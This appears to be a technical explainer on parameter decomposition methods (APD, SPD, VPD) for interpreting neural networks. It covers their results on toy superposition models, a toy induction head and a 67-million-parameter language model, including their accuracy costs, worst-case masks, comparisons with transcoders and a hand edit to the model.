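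The measure is asymmetric by design. Suppose subcomponent *c* writes 3 and 4 to two neurons and is active at 100 positions, while *c′* writes 0 and 1 and is active at 50 of those positions, always with the same strength. Then $I_{c,c'}$ is 0.08 and $I_{c',c}$ is 4, because *c′* hardly affects what happens to *c*, but *c* largely determines how the neuron that *c′* writes to responds.

In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones fell within groups found by the clustering algorithm, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had noticeably more large scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean its decomposition is somewhat pathological.

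These results are mildly encouraging, but the measure is crude, as Bushnaq and colleagues stress. It does not measure whether an interaction affects the model's output. It also gives a high score to two subcomponents that push the same neuron far into its positive range, where the activation function is nearly linear and their contributions add. Even if most pairs score low, thousands of weak interactions could still matter together.

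### Parameters left whole

APD and SPD leave a network's biases together in one always-active component, although Braun and colleagues note that one could fold each layer's biases into its weight matrix as an extra column. Descriptions of individual mechanisms therefore leave out their biases. In the AND neuron example, the −1 that keeps the neuron inactive unless both inputs are on is a bias. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that in a toy model where each input feature has its own mechanism, a mechanism strictly speaking includes one entry of the bias vector as well as its weights. That entry sets the threshold that filters out interference from other features, but the decomposition does not assign it to the feature.

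In the toy models with MLP layers, Braun and colleagues used APD to decompose only the MLP matrices, not the embedding and unembedding matrices that carry information into and out of the network. SPD's experiments on those models did the same. This omission matters little, because the embeddings are fixed random matrices that the network did not learn.

VPD does not decompose the language model's learned embeddings, which form a table with 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens. The model uses this table twice, first to turn tokens into vectors and then to turn the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The attribution graph for "her" therefore starts at the table's row for "princess" and ends at its row for "her". The subcomponents in between show how the model carries gender from one word to the other, but the decomposition does not describe how the two rows encode it.

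## Results on toy models with known mechanisms

A decomposition is hard to evaluate when the network's mechanisms are unknown. Researchers therefore first tested APD and SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, because they had designed the task or set the weights by hand. With these networks, they could check whether each component matches a real mechanism, as well as whether the components add up to the weights and the selected ones reproduce the output.

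### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest test is a toy model of superposition. It squeezes a list of numbers into a shorter list and then tries to restore the original:

$$\hat{x}=\max(0,\;W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Braun and colleagues used one version with five inputs and two hidden dimensions, and another with 40 inputs and ten hidden dimensions. Each input, or feature, is present 5 per cent of the time, with a value between 0 and 1. Column *c* of *W* is the direction in which the model stores feature *c*. In the smaller version, the five columns point to the corners of a pentagon, so every feature overlaps with its neighbours.

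Suppose the columns have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, it adds 1.44 to its own output and about 0.44 to each of its two neighbours. The bias brings these to 0.99 and zero, which is nearly right. If only feature *c* is present, a matrix that keeps column *c* of *W* and sets the rest to zero gives almost the same output as *W*. The five matrices of this kind are the true mechanisms. Each has rank one, and they add up to *W*. A standard method such as singular value decomposition could not find them, because it splits a rank-two matrix into only two pieces.

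To score a decomposition, Braun and colleagues take each column of *W* and find the component whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction. They average the cosine of the angle between the two columns (1 means the same direction) and the ratio of their lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the measurements with SPD.

| Model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
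|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD finds the right directions, and Braun and colleagues observe that its components sum to *W*. But each column is too short in the component meant to hold it, by about 11 per cent in the small model and 7 per cent in the larger one.

### Where the missing weight went

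If the components add up to the right total and the main one holds only 89 per cent of a column, the other components must hold the remaining 11 per cent. Braun and colleagues suspect this too, and think it happens because the original model's output contains some interference, which the selected components are trained to reproduce. A component that holds only column 1 cannot affect output 2. To reproduce interference from feature 1 in output 2, it also needs a little of column 2, so each component picks up small amounts of the others' mechanisms. Braun and colleagues also attribute the spread to the simplicity penalty, which favours smaller weights.

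The direction score cannot detect this because it compares one column at a time, regardless of what else the component contains. A component with the correct first column and a tenth of each of the other four would still score 1.

Shrinkage also reduces the output. The signal in this model passes through *W* twice, so a component at 89 per cent of its proper size transmits only about 80 per cent of the signal. In the pentagon example, the output for the first feature would fall from 0.99 to 0.70 if its component ran alone. The weight sum is unaffected because the total still includes the missing part.

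APD's settings suggest another cause. With five features that are each present 5 per cent of the time, a batch of 2,048 inputs contains about 512 active features, but APD makes only 432 component selections across the batch. In the larger model, there are about 4,096 active features and 2,048 selections. Features with very small values may not need a component, but the shortage still favors components that each perform a small part of another's computation.

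SPD does not penalise the size of the weights, and the lengths it learns are within about 1 per cent of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents for the small model. Five learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result held across different random seeds.

### A hidden identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the problem harder by inserting an identity matrix between the two uses of *W*:

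$$\hat{x}=\max(0,\;W^{\top}I\,Wx+b).$$

This setup tests the claim that decomposing the weights avoids feature splitting. A transcoder could describe the identity matrix *I* with five latents, one per feature, or with many more, but a weight decomposition should treat it as a single mechanism. In the small model, *I* has rank two, so it needs at least two rank-one subcomponents. The correct decomposition therefore has two subcomponents for *I*, along with five for *W*.

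SPD found these seven and left the remaining subcomponents with negligible weights. In the larger version, it also split the identity matrix into only ten pieces, although 40 features pass through it. APD failed to find the true mechanisms in this model.

SPD's directions for the columns of *W* again matched the true directions to three decimal places. Their lengths averaged 0.992 times the true lengths in the small model and 1.031 times in the larger one. The larger model's 3 per cent excess is small, but either other subcomponents subtract it or it remains as an error in the weight sum.

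The two pieces of the small identity matrix mean little individually, because both are important on almost every input and any other pair of perpendicular directions would have worked equally well.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

In the toy model of superposition, the hidden layer only stores features. Braun and colleagues designed another network to compute more functions than it has neurons, which they called compressed computation. It has 100 inputs, each present 1 per cent of the time with a value between −1 and 1, and it should return

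$$y_i=x_i+\max(0,x_i)$$

for every one of them. A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide, a single MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds to it, and the transpose of the same random matrix reads out the answers. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP has to supply the 100 functions max(0, $x_i$).

The trained network treats all 100 inputs about equally, using several neurons for each. Its average error is lower than that of the obvious solution, which assigns one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The network is still not very accurate. When one input is set to 1, it returns about 1.6 instead of 2. A good decomposition should reproduce the network's output of 1.6 rather than the correct answer.

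APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that never become active, and found 100 that each handle one input. To check them, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads an input by how strongly it writes to the corresponding output. By this measure, each component used the same neurons as the original network did for that input, although the components were again too small. Much of the shrinkage here occurred because APD often had more selections than it needed and spread one function over several components, whereas in the superposition model it had too few.

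They also switched off half the components at random. The output changed only slightly when the component for the active input stayed on, but the error was much larger when that component was removed. In both cases, the errors formed two clusters instead of one, because some components also computed part of the output for a second input. Removing such a component increases the error whenever its second input is present.

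SPD agreed with APD about the matrix that leads into the neurons. It found 100 subcomponents, one for each input, with neuron contributions very close to the original's. The methods disagreed about the matrix that leads out of the neurons, which APD had split into about 100 parts, one for each input. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all important on every input, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that it was a single mechanism of rank 50.

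APD's and SPD's components are both meant to add up to the same matrix, so the weight-sum condition gives no reason to prefer either set. The researchers also couldn't check them against a known mechanism, because before running SPD they were unsure what the true mechanism was and thought either answer possible. They now consider APD's answer an error caused by a poor choice of *k*, because SPD's components reproduce the neuron contributions more closely, do not mix inputs, and better fit a theory of computation in superposition.

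### Why the two matrices came apart differently

Much of SPD's result follows from geometry. The 100 inputs enter the residual stream along 100 random directions. Since the stream has 1,000 dimensions, these directions are linearly independent, and one can construct 100 rank-one matrices that each give a nonzero output for one input and zero for the other 99. A reader pointed this out in an online discussion of the SPD paper. The construction works whatever the neurons do with the inputs, so even an untrained input matrix could be divided this way.

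The neuron activations have only 50 dimensions, so the activation patterns for 100 inputs cannot be linearly independent. A rank-one piece made for one pattern will also respond to others. Such pieces can work in APD because its training switches off all the unselected ones, but SPD's random masks leave unselected pieces partly on, which exposes the interference.

The reader complained that SPD had therefore revealed nothing about the output matrix, which is the interesting one because it has to turn 50 numbers into 100 answers. One of the developers replied that a network computing in superposition usually performs best when this matrix acts as one linear map, because reading out each circuit separately adds a lot of noise. If so, a single large component describes the matrix correctly but not very informatively.

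The same developer was confident that SPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than its larger dimension, but acknowledged that no toy model in the paper shows this directly. The 2-by-5 matrix in the pentagon model has five mechanisms, and the input matrix here has 100 mechanisms and 1,000 columns. SPD has recovered separate mechanisms where the inputs to a matrix can be distinguished exactly, but these results do not show how well it works when they cannot.

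### Does the network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues suspected that their model's solution did not depend on rarely active inputs in the way that computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusing the two.

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's apparent success to an accident of the design. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular. They typically overlap by about 0.03, so when one input is 1, the residual stream adds roughly 0.03 or −0.03 to each of the other 99 outputs. The MLP is therefore trained on two jobs. It has to compute the functions and also cancel this mixing:

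$$\text{target for the MLP}=\max(0,x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix *M* contains the corrections.

Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gives an error of 0.083 per feature, on a scale that adjusts for how often features occur. The trained network reaches about 0.06, and this advantage comes from correcting the mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing matrix, the advantage disappeared. When they restored it at different strengths, the loss fell almost linearly at first as the mixing increased, and rose again only when the mixing became large. A symmetric matrix of random numbers worked nearly as well as the original.

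To test whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. The error jumped back to the level of the obvious solution or above. They also found that the neurons read and write mostly within a 50-dimensional space that the mixing matrix singles out. They did not fully work out how the network does the task.

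In the discussion of the SPD paper, one of its developers accepted that the model was not as good a test as they had hoped. APD and SPD did find components that match the network's weights and use the same neurons, but these results no longer show that the methods separated 100 functions computed in superposition. The dispute also casts doubt on the description of each component. The component for input 42 contains the weights that correct that input's effect on the other outputs, but the label "computes max(0, $x_{42}$)" does not mention them. A decomposition can therefore account for both the weights and the output while its labels omit the correction that gave the network its advantage.

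Other researchers have since trained a version that does appear to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, so that neglecting any one function raises the loss sharply. Their network learned only half of the 100 functions with the squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power. Each input turns on its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix approximately reverses this code. A network built from only three numbers and a list of the combinations has an error just 13 per cent higher than the trained network's. The researchers plan to test parameter decomposition on the trained network, which would supply the comparison that the original model was meant to provide.

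### Mechanisms that span several layers

A component in APD can include weights from any layer. Braun and colleagues tested this by dividing the compressed-computation model's 50 neurons between two MLPs. APD started with 200 components and found ones that used the right neurons in both layers. The results were messier than with one layer, and more components handled two inputs instead of one.

SPD gave cleaner results on the same network. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but one from each layer proved important for the same input, so the researchers could treat the two as a single mechanism. The two output matrices again formed one large component, now spread across both layers. However, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were slightly but systematically larger than those of the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that the settings may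 have been poor.

The deeper model has 102 inputs and 51 neurons divided among three MLPs. APD struggled with models of this depth. SPD separated the 102 functions and found a single output component of rank 51, without the excess seen in the two-layer model. However, the results for both deeper models varied with the random seed.

Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand so that they would know which weights belonged together. Its inputs are a number between 0 and 5 and four on–off switches. Each switch turns on a different wavy function of the number, and the output is the sum of the functions that are on. Each function has its own ten neurons, so each nonzero weight belongs to exactly one mechanism.

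APD's selected components reproduced all four functions almost perfectly. But some components contained weights that are zero in the original network, and some output weights belonging to two of the functions had moved into other components. A weight that is zero in the original can appear in a component only if other components cancel it or the sum is slightly wrong. These errors can be found only by comparing the components with the known mechanisms, because the output is almost unaffected. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty penalizes weights that are alone in a layer too heavily, which would encourage training to move them. The training objective for this network also gave the weight-sum term a coefficient of 0.1, while the minimality and simplicity terms each had a coefficient of 5.

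### Finding settings that work

The hand-built network was also the hardest to decompose. Small changes in the settings produced very different results, and Braun and colleagues say they picked the published example from many runs. APD was also brittle on the pentagon model, where it succeeded only after they calculated attributions from the components' own network instead of the original. That change did not help elsewhere.

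In APD's experiments, the results depended heavily on the weights given to the loss terms, but little on the learning rate or batch size. The simplicity coefficient was 0.7 for the small superposition model and 20 for the larger one. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with larger toy models, and think heavy interference may be part of the reason very small ones were harder.

SPD needs less tuning, but its importance penalty still has to suit the network. Bushnaq and colleagues used coefficients from 0.003 for the pentagon model down to 0.000005 for the three-layer model, although these are not strictly comparable because the exponent in the penalty also changed. When the coefficient is too high in the compressed-computation model, SPD produces spurious pieces of the output matrix that correspond roughly to the 100 inputs, so a wrong setting can give a tidy result close to APD's.

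### A toy induction head

The networks so far have no attention layers. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. Its input is 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance.

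This requires two steps. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends to the previous token and records its identity. In the second layer, the special token at the end attends to the token carrying that record and copies that token's identity. Whether a token matters depends on its position, so Christensen and Smith gave SPD's importance predictor a small attention network.

Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents for each matrix. In the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices, only one subcomponent per matrix was ever important, mainly at the positions where the two steps take place. The second layer's value matrix, which copies the token's identity, used 11 in all and about five at a time. Christensen and Smith believe it needs several because one direction could not clearly separate 128 tokens.

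The single key subcomponent in the first layer appears to match each token with the position after it. Withholding the position information from the query of the token that should attend back reduced its attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09. A simple alternative, which repeatedly removes the weakest singular direction from any matrix, needed more pieces than SPD to match the model's output.

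The different kinds of error in this decomposition are very unequal:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error in the weight sum | 0.000000003 |
| Error in the output with each mask set to its importance | 0.0001 |
| KL divergence of attention, first layer | 0.385 |
| KL divergence of attention, second layer | 0.002 |

A typical weight is off by about 0.00005, and the answers are nearly identical to the original model's, but the first layer distributes its attention quite differently. Much of this difference may be harmless, because a position with no active query subcomponent spreads its attention evenly whatever the original did, and only one position's attention in the first layer matters for the answer. Still, a decomposition can reproduce the weights and the output almost exactly and differ in the intermediate steps.

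The output error also comes from a lenient test. Christensen and Smith trained partly with masks equal to the importances, and measured the error with the same kind of mask. The VPD developers later warned that a good score with such masks is easy to obtain and is weak evidence about mechanisms. The training also used random masks, which makes the result more credible than the score alone would.

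The tiny error in the weight sum is calculated using all 100 subcomponents of each matrix. In five of the six matrices, 99 of them are never important, so the explanation omits everything in those matrices beyond a single rank-one piece. Omitting the rest may be correct, since training scored only the model's final prediction and the remaining weights may have no function, but the sum would be just as accurate if they did.

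### The help that a known answer gives

With a toy model, researchers can adjust the settings until the components match the mechanisms they expect. This shows that good settings exist, but not that anyone could recognise them without already knowing the mechanisms. In the hand-built network, for example, nobody could have told from the output alone that weights were in the wrong components.

Knowing the mechanisms in advance also removes the problem of how to group components. SPD produces rank-one matrices in single layers, and the researchers grouped those that belonged to the same input because they knew there were 100 or 102 functions to find. Bushnaq and colleagues did not introduce an explicit grouping method until VPD.

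Reconstruction is also easier in these models. When mechanisms are few and almost separate, a short list of components can give nearly the right output, so the requirements for an exact sum, a short list and an accurate output barely conflict. The experiments do not show how much accuracy a short list would sacrifice in a network with thousands of overlapping mechanisms. They also do not show how well the decompositions would withstand deliberately harmful masks, since according to Bushnaq and colleagues nobody had measured this for SPD before VPD.

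Knowing the answer in advance helps less when the toy model is a transformer. Christensen and Smith knew which two steps their model had to perform, but not which weights performed them. Their evidence that SPD found the right weights comes largely from removing components and observing the output.

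## The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model

The toy models did not show how much accuracy a real language model would lose with a short list of components. In the VPD study, published in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer of a small language model and measured this loss.

The model is a transformer with four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, for 100,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each.

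### Live and dead subcomponents

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents: 512 for each query and key matrix, 1,024 for each value and attention output matrix, and 3,072 or 3,584 for each MLP matrix. By the end of training, only 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 had a causal importance above zero.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Used per token position |
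|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, so 205 of them contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers, depending on how many belong to MLP matrices. That is 1 to 3 per cent of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed.

The live subcomponents probably cannot add up to the original weights on their own. The 24 matrices can have a combined rank of up to 18,432, but there are only 9,972 live subcomponents, each of rank one. The second layer's query matrix, which has 768 rows and columns, has only 15 live subcomponents. The rest of that matrix is in Delta and in 497 dead subcomponents, which almost never appear in an explanation. Delta cannot be zero there unless the matrix has a rank of 512 or less, because VPD gave it only 512 subcomponents.

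These leftover weights may well do nothing, since a matrix can have full rank even if its inputs span only a few directions. The only way to show that they do nothing is to switch them off.

Delta's entries have a root-mean-square size of about 0.0015. Bushnaq and colleagues keep them small by multiplying the penalty on Delta's size by ten million, and by training on that penalty alone for 400 steps before the main run. At the end of training, the penalty still makes up 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6. Delta's size is a poor guide to its effect on the model, so the model's predictions without Delta are better evidence.

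### How much accuracy the short list costs

Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy on held-out text with different subcomponents running, always without Delta. Raising *e* to the cross-entropy gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The last column of the table gives the *pretraining compute recovered*, which is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

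| What is running | Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 15.2 | 1% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 17.1 | 14% | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 26% | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 27% | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 19.9 | 32% | 9.4% |
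| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 36% | 8.0% |

Leaving out Delta accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.23 nats lost when using the short list. The other 0.22, or about 96 per cent, comes from switching off subcomponents that are part of the sum, so a more exact sum would not recover it.

Random masks leave the unimportant subcomponents on at half strength on average, which is enough to recover almost half of the 0.22. If those subcomponents contributed only interference, switching them off should not worsen the predictions, unless later layers have adapted to the interference. But perplexity rises by 26 per cent, which suggests that many of them make useful contributions, each too small to outweigh its importance penalty.

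Leaving out Delta, the first step, raises perplexity by only 1 per cent, but this is equivalent to losing 18 per cent of the training compute. The two figures differ so much because the original model's loss fell slowly near the end of training, where a small gap in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. Every training step used the same amount of compute, so 8.0 per cent corresponds to step 8,000 and 11.8 per cent to step 11,800. Between those steps the loss fell by 0.08 nats, nearly 40 times as fast per step as over the last 17,600 steps, when it fell by 0.01. The 18 per cent figure is imprecise, because two losses rounded to 2.71 and 2.72 could differ by almost nothing or by nearly 0.02.

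Cross-entropy understates how much the outputs differ, because a masked model can make different mistakes from the original without making many more. When Bushnaq and colleagues put random masks on a random selection of the matrices, the KL divergence from the original averaged 0.24 nats, whereas random masks on all the matrices raised the cross-entropy by only 0.13. The hidden activations also differ, with a mean squared error of 0.41 under random masks and 0.85 when the importances serve as masks. Training a decomposition to match those activations directly lowered the error under random masks only to 0.33. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want this error to reach zero, because a perfect match would also reproduce the noise from superposition.

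Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other published figure for compute recovered, which was 10 per cent for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced the activations of a single layer. They compare this with VPD's 8 to 27 per cent for a whole model, but caution that the comparison assumes the two models were about equally close to the best use of their training compute. This matters because the score depends on the learning curve as well as the gap in loss. Even a tiny gap would give a low score if the model's loss had almost stopped falling, whereas a model whose training stopped early would score well despite a large gap.

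The upper end of VPD's range also comes from random masks, which leave every unselected subcomponent partly on. A sparse autoencoder runs only on its selected latents, so the comparable range for VPD is 8 to 12 per cent. VPD achieves this while replacing 24 matrices rather than one layer's activations, but GPT-4 is a much larger network with far more to capture. These differences are too great for the comparison to show which method leaves less unexplained.

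### Worst-case masks

To look for the worst case, Bushnaq and colleagues took 128 texts of 512 tokens and let an optimiser adjust the masks of the unimportant subcomponents. The longer it searched, the more damage it found:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) | As a multiple of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.5 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 3.1 |
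| 320 | 40.2 | 5.0 |

A uniform guess over the 50,277-token vocabulary has a cross-entropy of ln 50,277, or 10.83 nats. Its KL divergence from the original model is smaller because KL divergence excludes the original model's own entropy. If that entropy is about 2.7 nats, as it would be for a well-calibrated model, the divergence is about 8.1 nats.

Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, the masked model becomes worse than guessing uniformly among all tokens. This can happen when it puts almost all its probability on wrong tokens. If the original model assigns a token a probability of nearly 1, a divergence of 25 nats means the masked model gives that token a chance of about 1 in 72 billion.

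In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. Only each token's own embedding then reaches the output, and because the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, it probably predicts that every token will repeat. The 320-step search produces a divergence 60 per cent as large, although it cannot weaken any subcomponent with an importance of 1. Part of this divergence may come from harmless noise that the optimiser exploits, which is why the developers do not require complete robustness.

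The decomposition does better against a weak search. When the search for masks runs for 20 steps, the model still writes text that is "not *entirely* nonsensical", which surprised the researchers.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they had "under-appreciated" the importance of adversarial, or worst-case, masks. They had expected random masks to be enough, as they were in many of SPD's toy models. The idea behind SPD was that a decomposition trained on enough random removals would tolerate practically all of them. This would be true if the error under random masks reached zero, but in a language model it never does.

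The control run without the adversarial loss did especially badly when the unimportant subcomponents were nearly off. At a typical position, about 38,700 subcomponents have zero importance, and the average of that many random masks almost always lies within 0.003 of one half. Training with random masks therefore prepares a decomposition for a network in which the unselected subcomponents run at about half strength on average. Testing whether the selected subcomponents are sufficient requires turning the others off. Even the final decomposition predicts text better with random masks than with the unselected subcomponents off.

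### Transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy. Because transcoder latents and VPD subcomponents are different kinds of unit, the researchers counted active units in three ways: per matrix or transcoder, per reconstructed MLP output, and by the number of parameters in use. By all three counts, VPD raised cross-entropy less for a given number of active units.

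This lead depended on the training objective. Researchers usually train a transcoder to match the output of its MLP, whereas VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test measured. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD no longer led in every comparison.

The new transcoders had a different weakness. When transcoders replace several MLPs, a later one can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders under each condition, and others one layer at a time with the rest of the model intact. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders. The first two figures under "Tested as trained" are the best results. The transcoders trained one at a time were also tested with all four running together.

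| Method | Tested as trained (nats) | Tested under another condition (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained singly | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that accurately copied its MLP would do about equally well in every test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on inputs with errors had partly learned to compensate for each other's mistakes. They think VPD's higher loss under matched conditions is to be expected, because VPD doesn't compensate in this way.

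The researchers attribute VPD's stability to the weight sum, which keeps any selection of subcomponents within the original architecture, and to training with masks, which exposes the decomposition to many kinds of partial removal. The comparison cannot separate their effects because every VPD run had both.

VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million, which may affect the comparison between them. VPD also lost more when only the MLPs were restricted (0.32 to 0.42) than when all 24 matrices ran only their important subcomponents (0.23). Restricting fewer matrices should do less damage, so the two sets of measurements may not be directly comparable.

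### What the subcomponents respond to

A short, accurate list of subcomponents is of little use if nobody can interpret them, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested interpretability with intruder detection. They showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The task is easier when the texts on which the subcomponent is important have more in common.

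VPD's scores improved greatly when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. Subcomponents then did about as well as transcoders trained to match MLP outputs, and better than transcoders trained on final predictions. Ignoring the low importances is reasonable, since it worsens performance by only 0.01 nats. But the test measures whether a subcomponent's texts resemble each other, and a subcomponent can pass even if nobody knows what it does to the output.

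Many subcomponents in the second attention layer have recognisable subjects. One key subcomponent responds to the word "it", a value subcomponent to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a query subcomponent to forms of "to be". Removing subcomponents is a stricter check of what they do. In the bracket example, removing one MLP subcomponent lowered the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then still predicted a closing mark, but favoured other kinds, such as a round bracket.

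VPD also revealed structure that spans attention heads, the units into which researchers usually divide an attention layer. Many models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, that behaviour depends on a query subcomponent that is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key subcomponent that is important on 99.8 per cent. Both have substantial weights in several heads. Of the query subcomponents the researchers removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it.

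Other subcomponents are harder to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write labels for 10,000 of them from up to 30 examples each. One attention output subcomponent has the label "fires universally on most tokens", and another's label includes the phrase "lack of clear pattern". The labels also omit that two query subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens right after the first one in a text. In the last layer, one attention output subcomponent seems to set the typical size of the activations. Removing it ruins the bracket prediction, although it probably isn't specific to brackets. Any accurate list would include these subcomponents, but listing them explains little about the prediction, so the residue here is in the description.

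### More subcomponents and different seeds

Giving VPD more subcomponents did not yield more live ones, which suggests that it does not split mechanisms into ever finer pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, two times and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live, meaning active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. The same pattern appeared in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a two-layer model trained on simple stories. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

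They also looked for splitting directly, by matching units from a small run to units from a large one. Two units match if the cosine similarity of their output directions is above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD.

The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run at all. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main decomposition with five random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the data. For each unit in one run they found the most similar unit in another, then averaged the cosines:

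| Units compared | Average best match between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, write vectors *u* | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors *v* | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD, components after grouping | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, rank-one matrices | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
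| Cross-layer transcoders trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their write vectors multiplied by the cosine between their read vectors. Two cosines of about 0.5 give about 0.25, close to the 0.28 in the table. A similarity of 0.28 is far above the value before training, so there is some agreement between runs, but it corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

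All five runs decomposed the same weights, so they aimed at the same totals, but their pieces differed considerably. The weight-sum constraint allows many different decompositions. The penalties for minimality and simplicity were supposed to remove this freedom, but in this model they removed only part of it. Transcoders trained on MLP outputs agree much better across seeds, perhaps because they have to match every number in those outputs, whereas VPD has to match only the final predictions.

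Goodfire's *Paper Summary* argues that subcomponents must reflect "real, computational structure" if they sum exactly to the original network, are simple, are rarely important and behave like the original. The seed results make it harder to regard any one set of subcomponents as that structure. Bushnaq and colleagues are more guarded in the paper itself, where they suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, since training tends to find networks in which many different arrangements work. If so, two runs can disagree without either being wrong. They consider agreement between seeds less important than mechanistic faithfulness, which still falls short of what they want on their own adversarial test.

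### Editing the model by hand

A good decomposition should also tell a researcher which weights to change. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every text emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting the letter "o" after eyes such as ":" or "=". They could not simply change what follows a colon, because colons mostly appear elsewhere. But the third layer's second MLP matrix has six subcomponents that respond specifically to the eyes of emoticons. They chose one and replaced its write vector *u*:

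$$W'=W+\Big(-\alpha\,\frac{u_{\text{o}}}{\lVert u_{\text{o}}\rVert}-u\Big)v^{\top}.$$

Here $u_{\text{o}}$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because the activations *a* at emoticons have a negative product $v^{\top}a$ with this subcomponent's read vector *v*. The two signs cancel, so the score of "o" rises.

The researchers compared the manual edit with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon, and on all other tokens in the dataset. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, the LoRA did better on both measures. The baseline relied partly on VPD, since the researchers found its training examples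 by looking for tokens on which the chosen subcomponent was important. But they also picked the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it, and they call the example "cherry picked".

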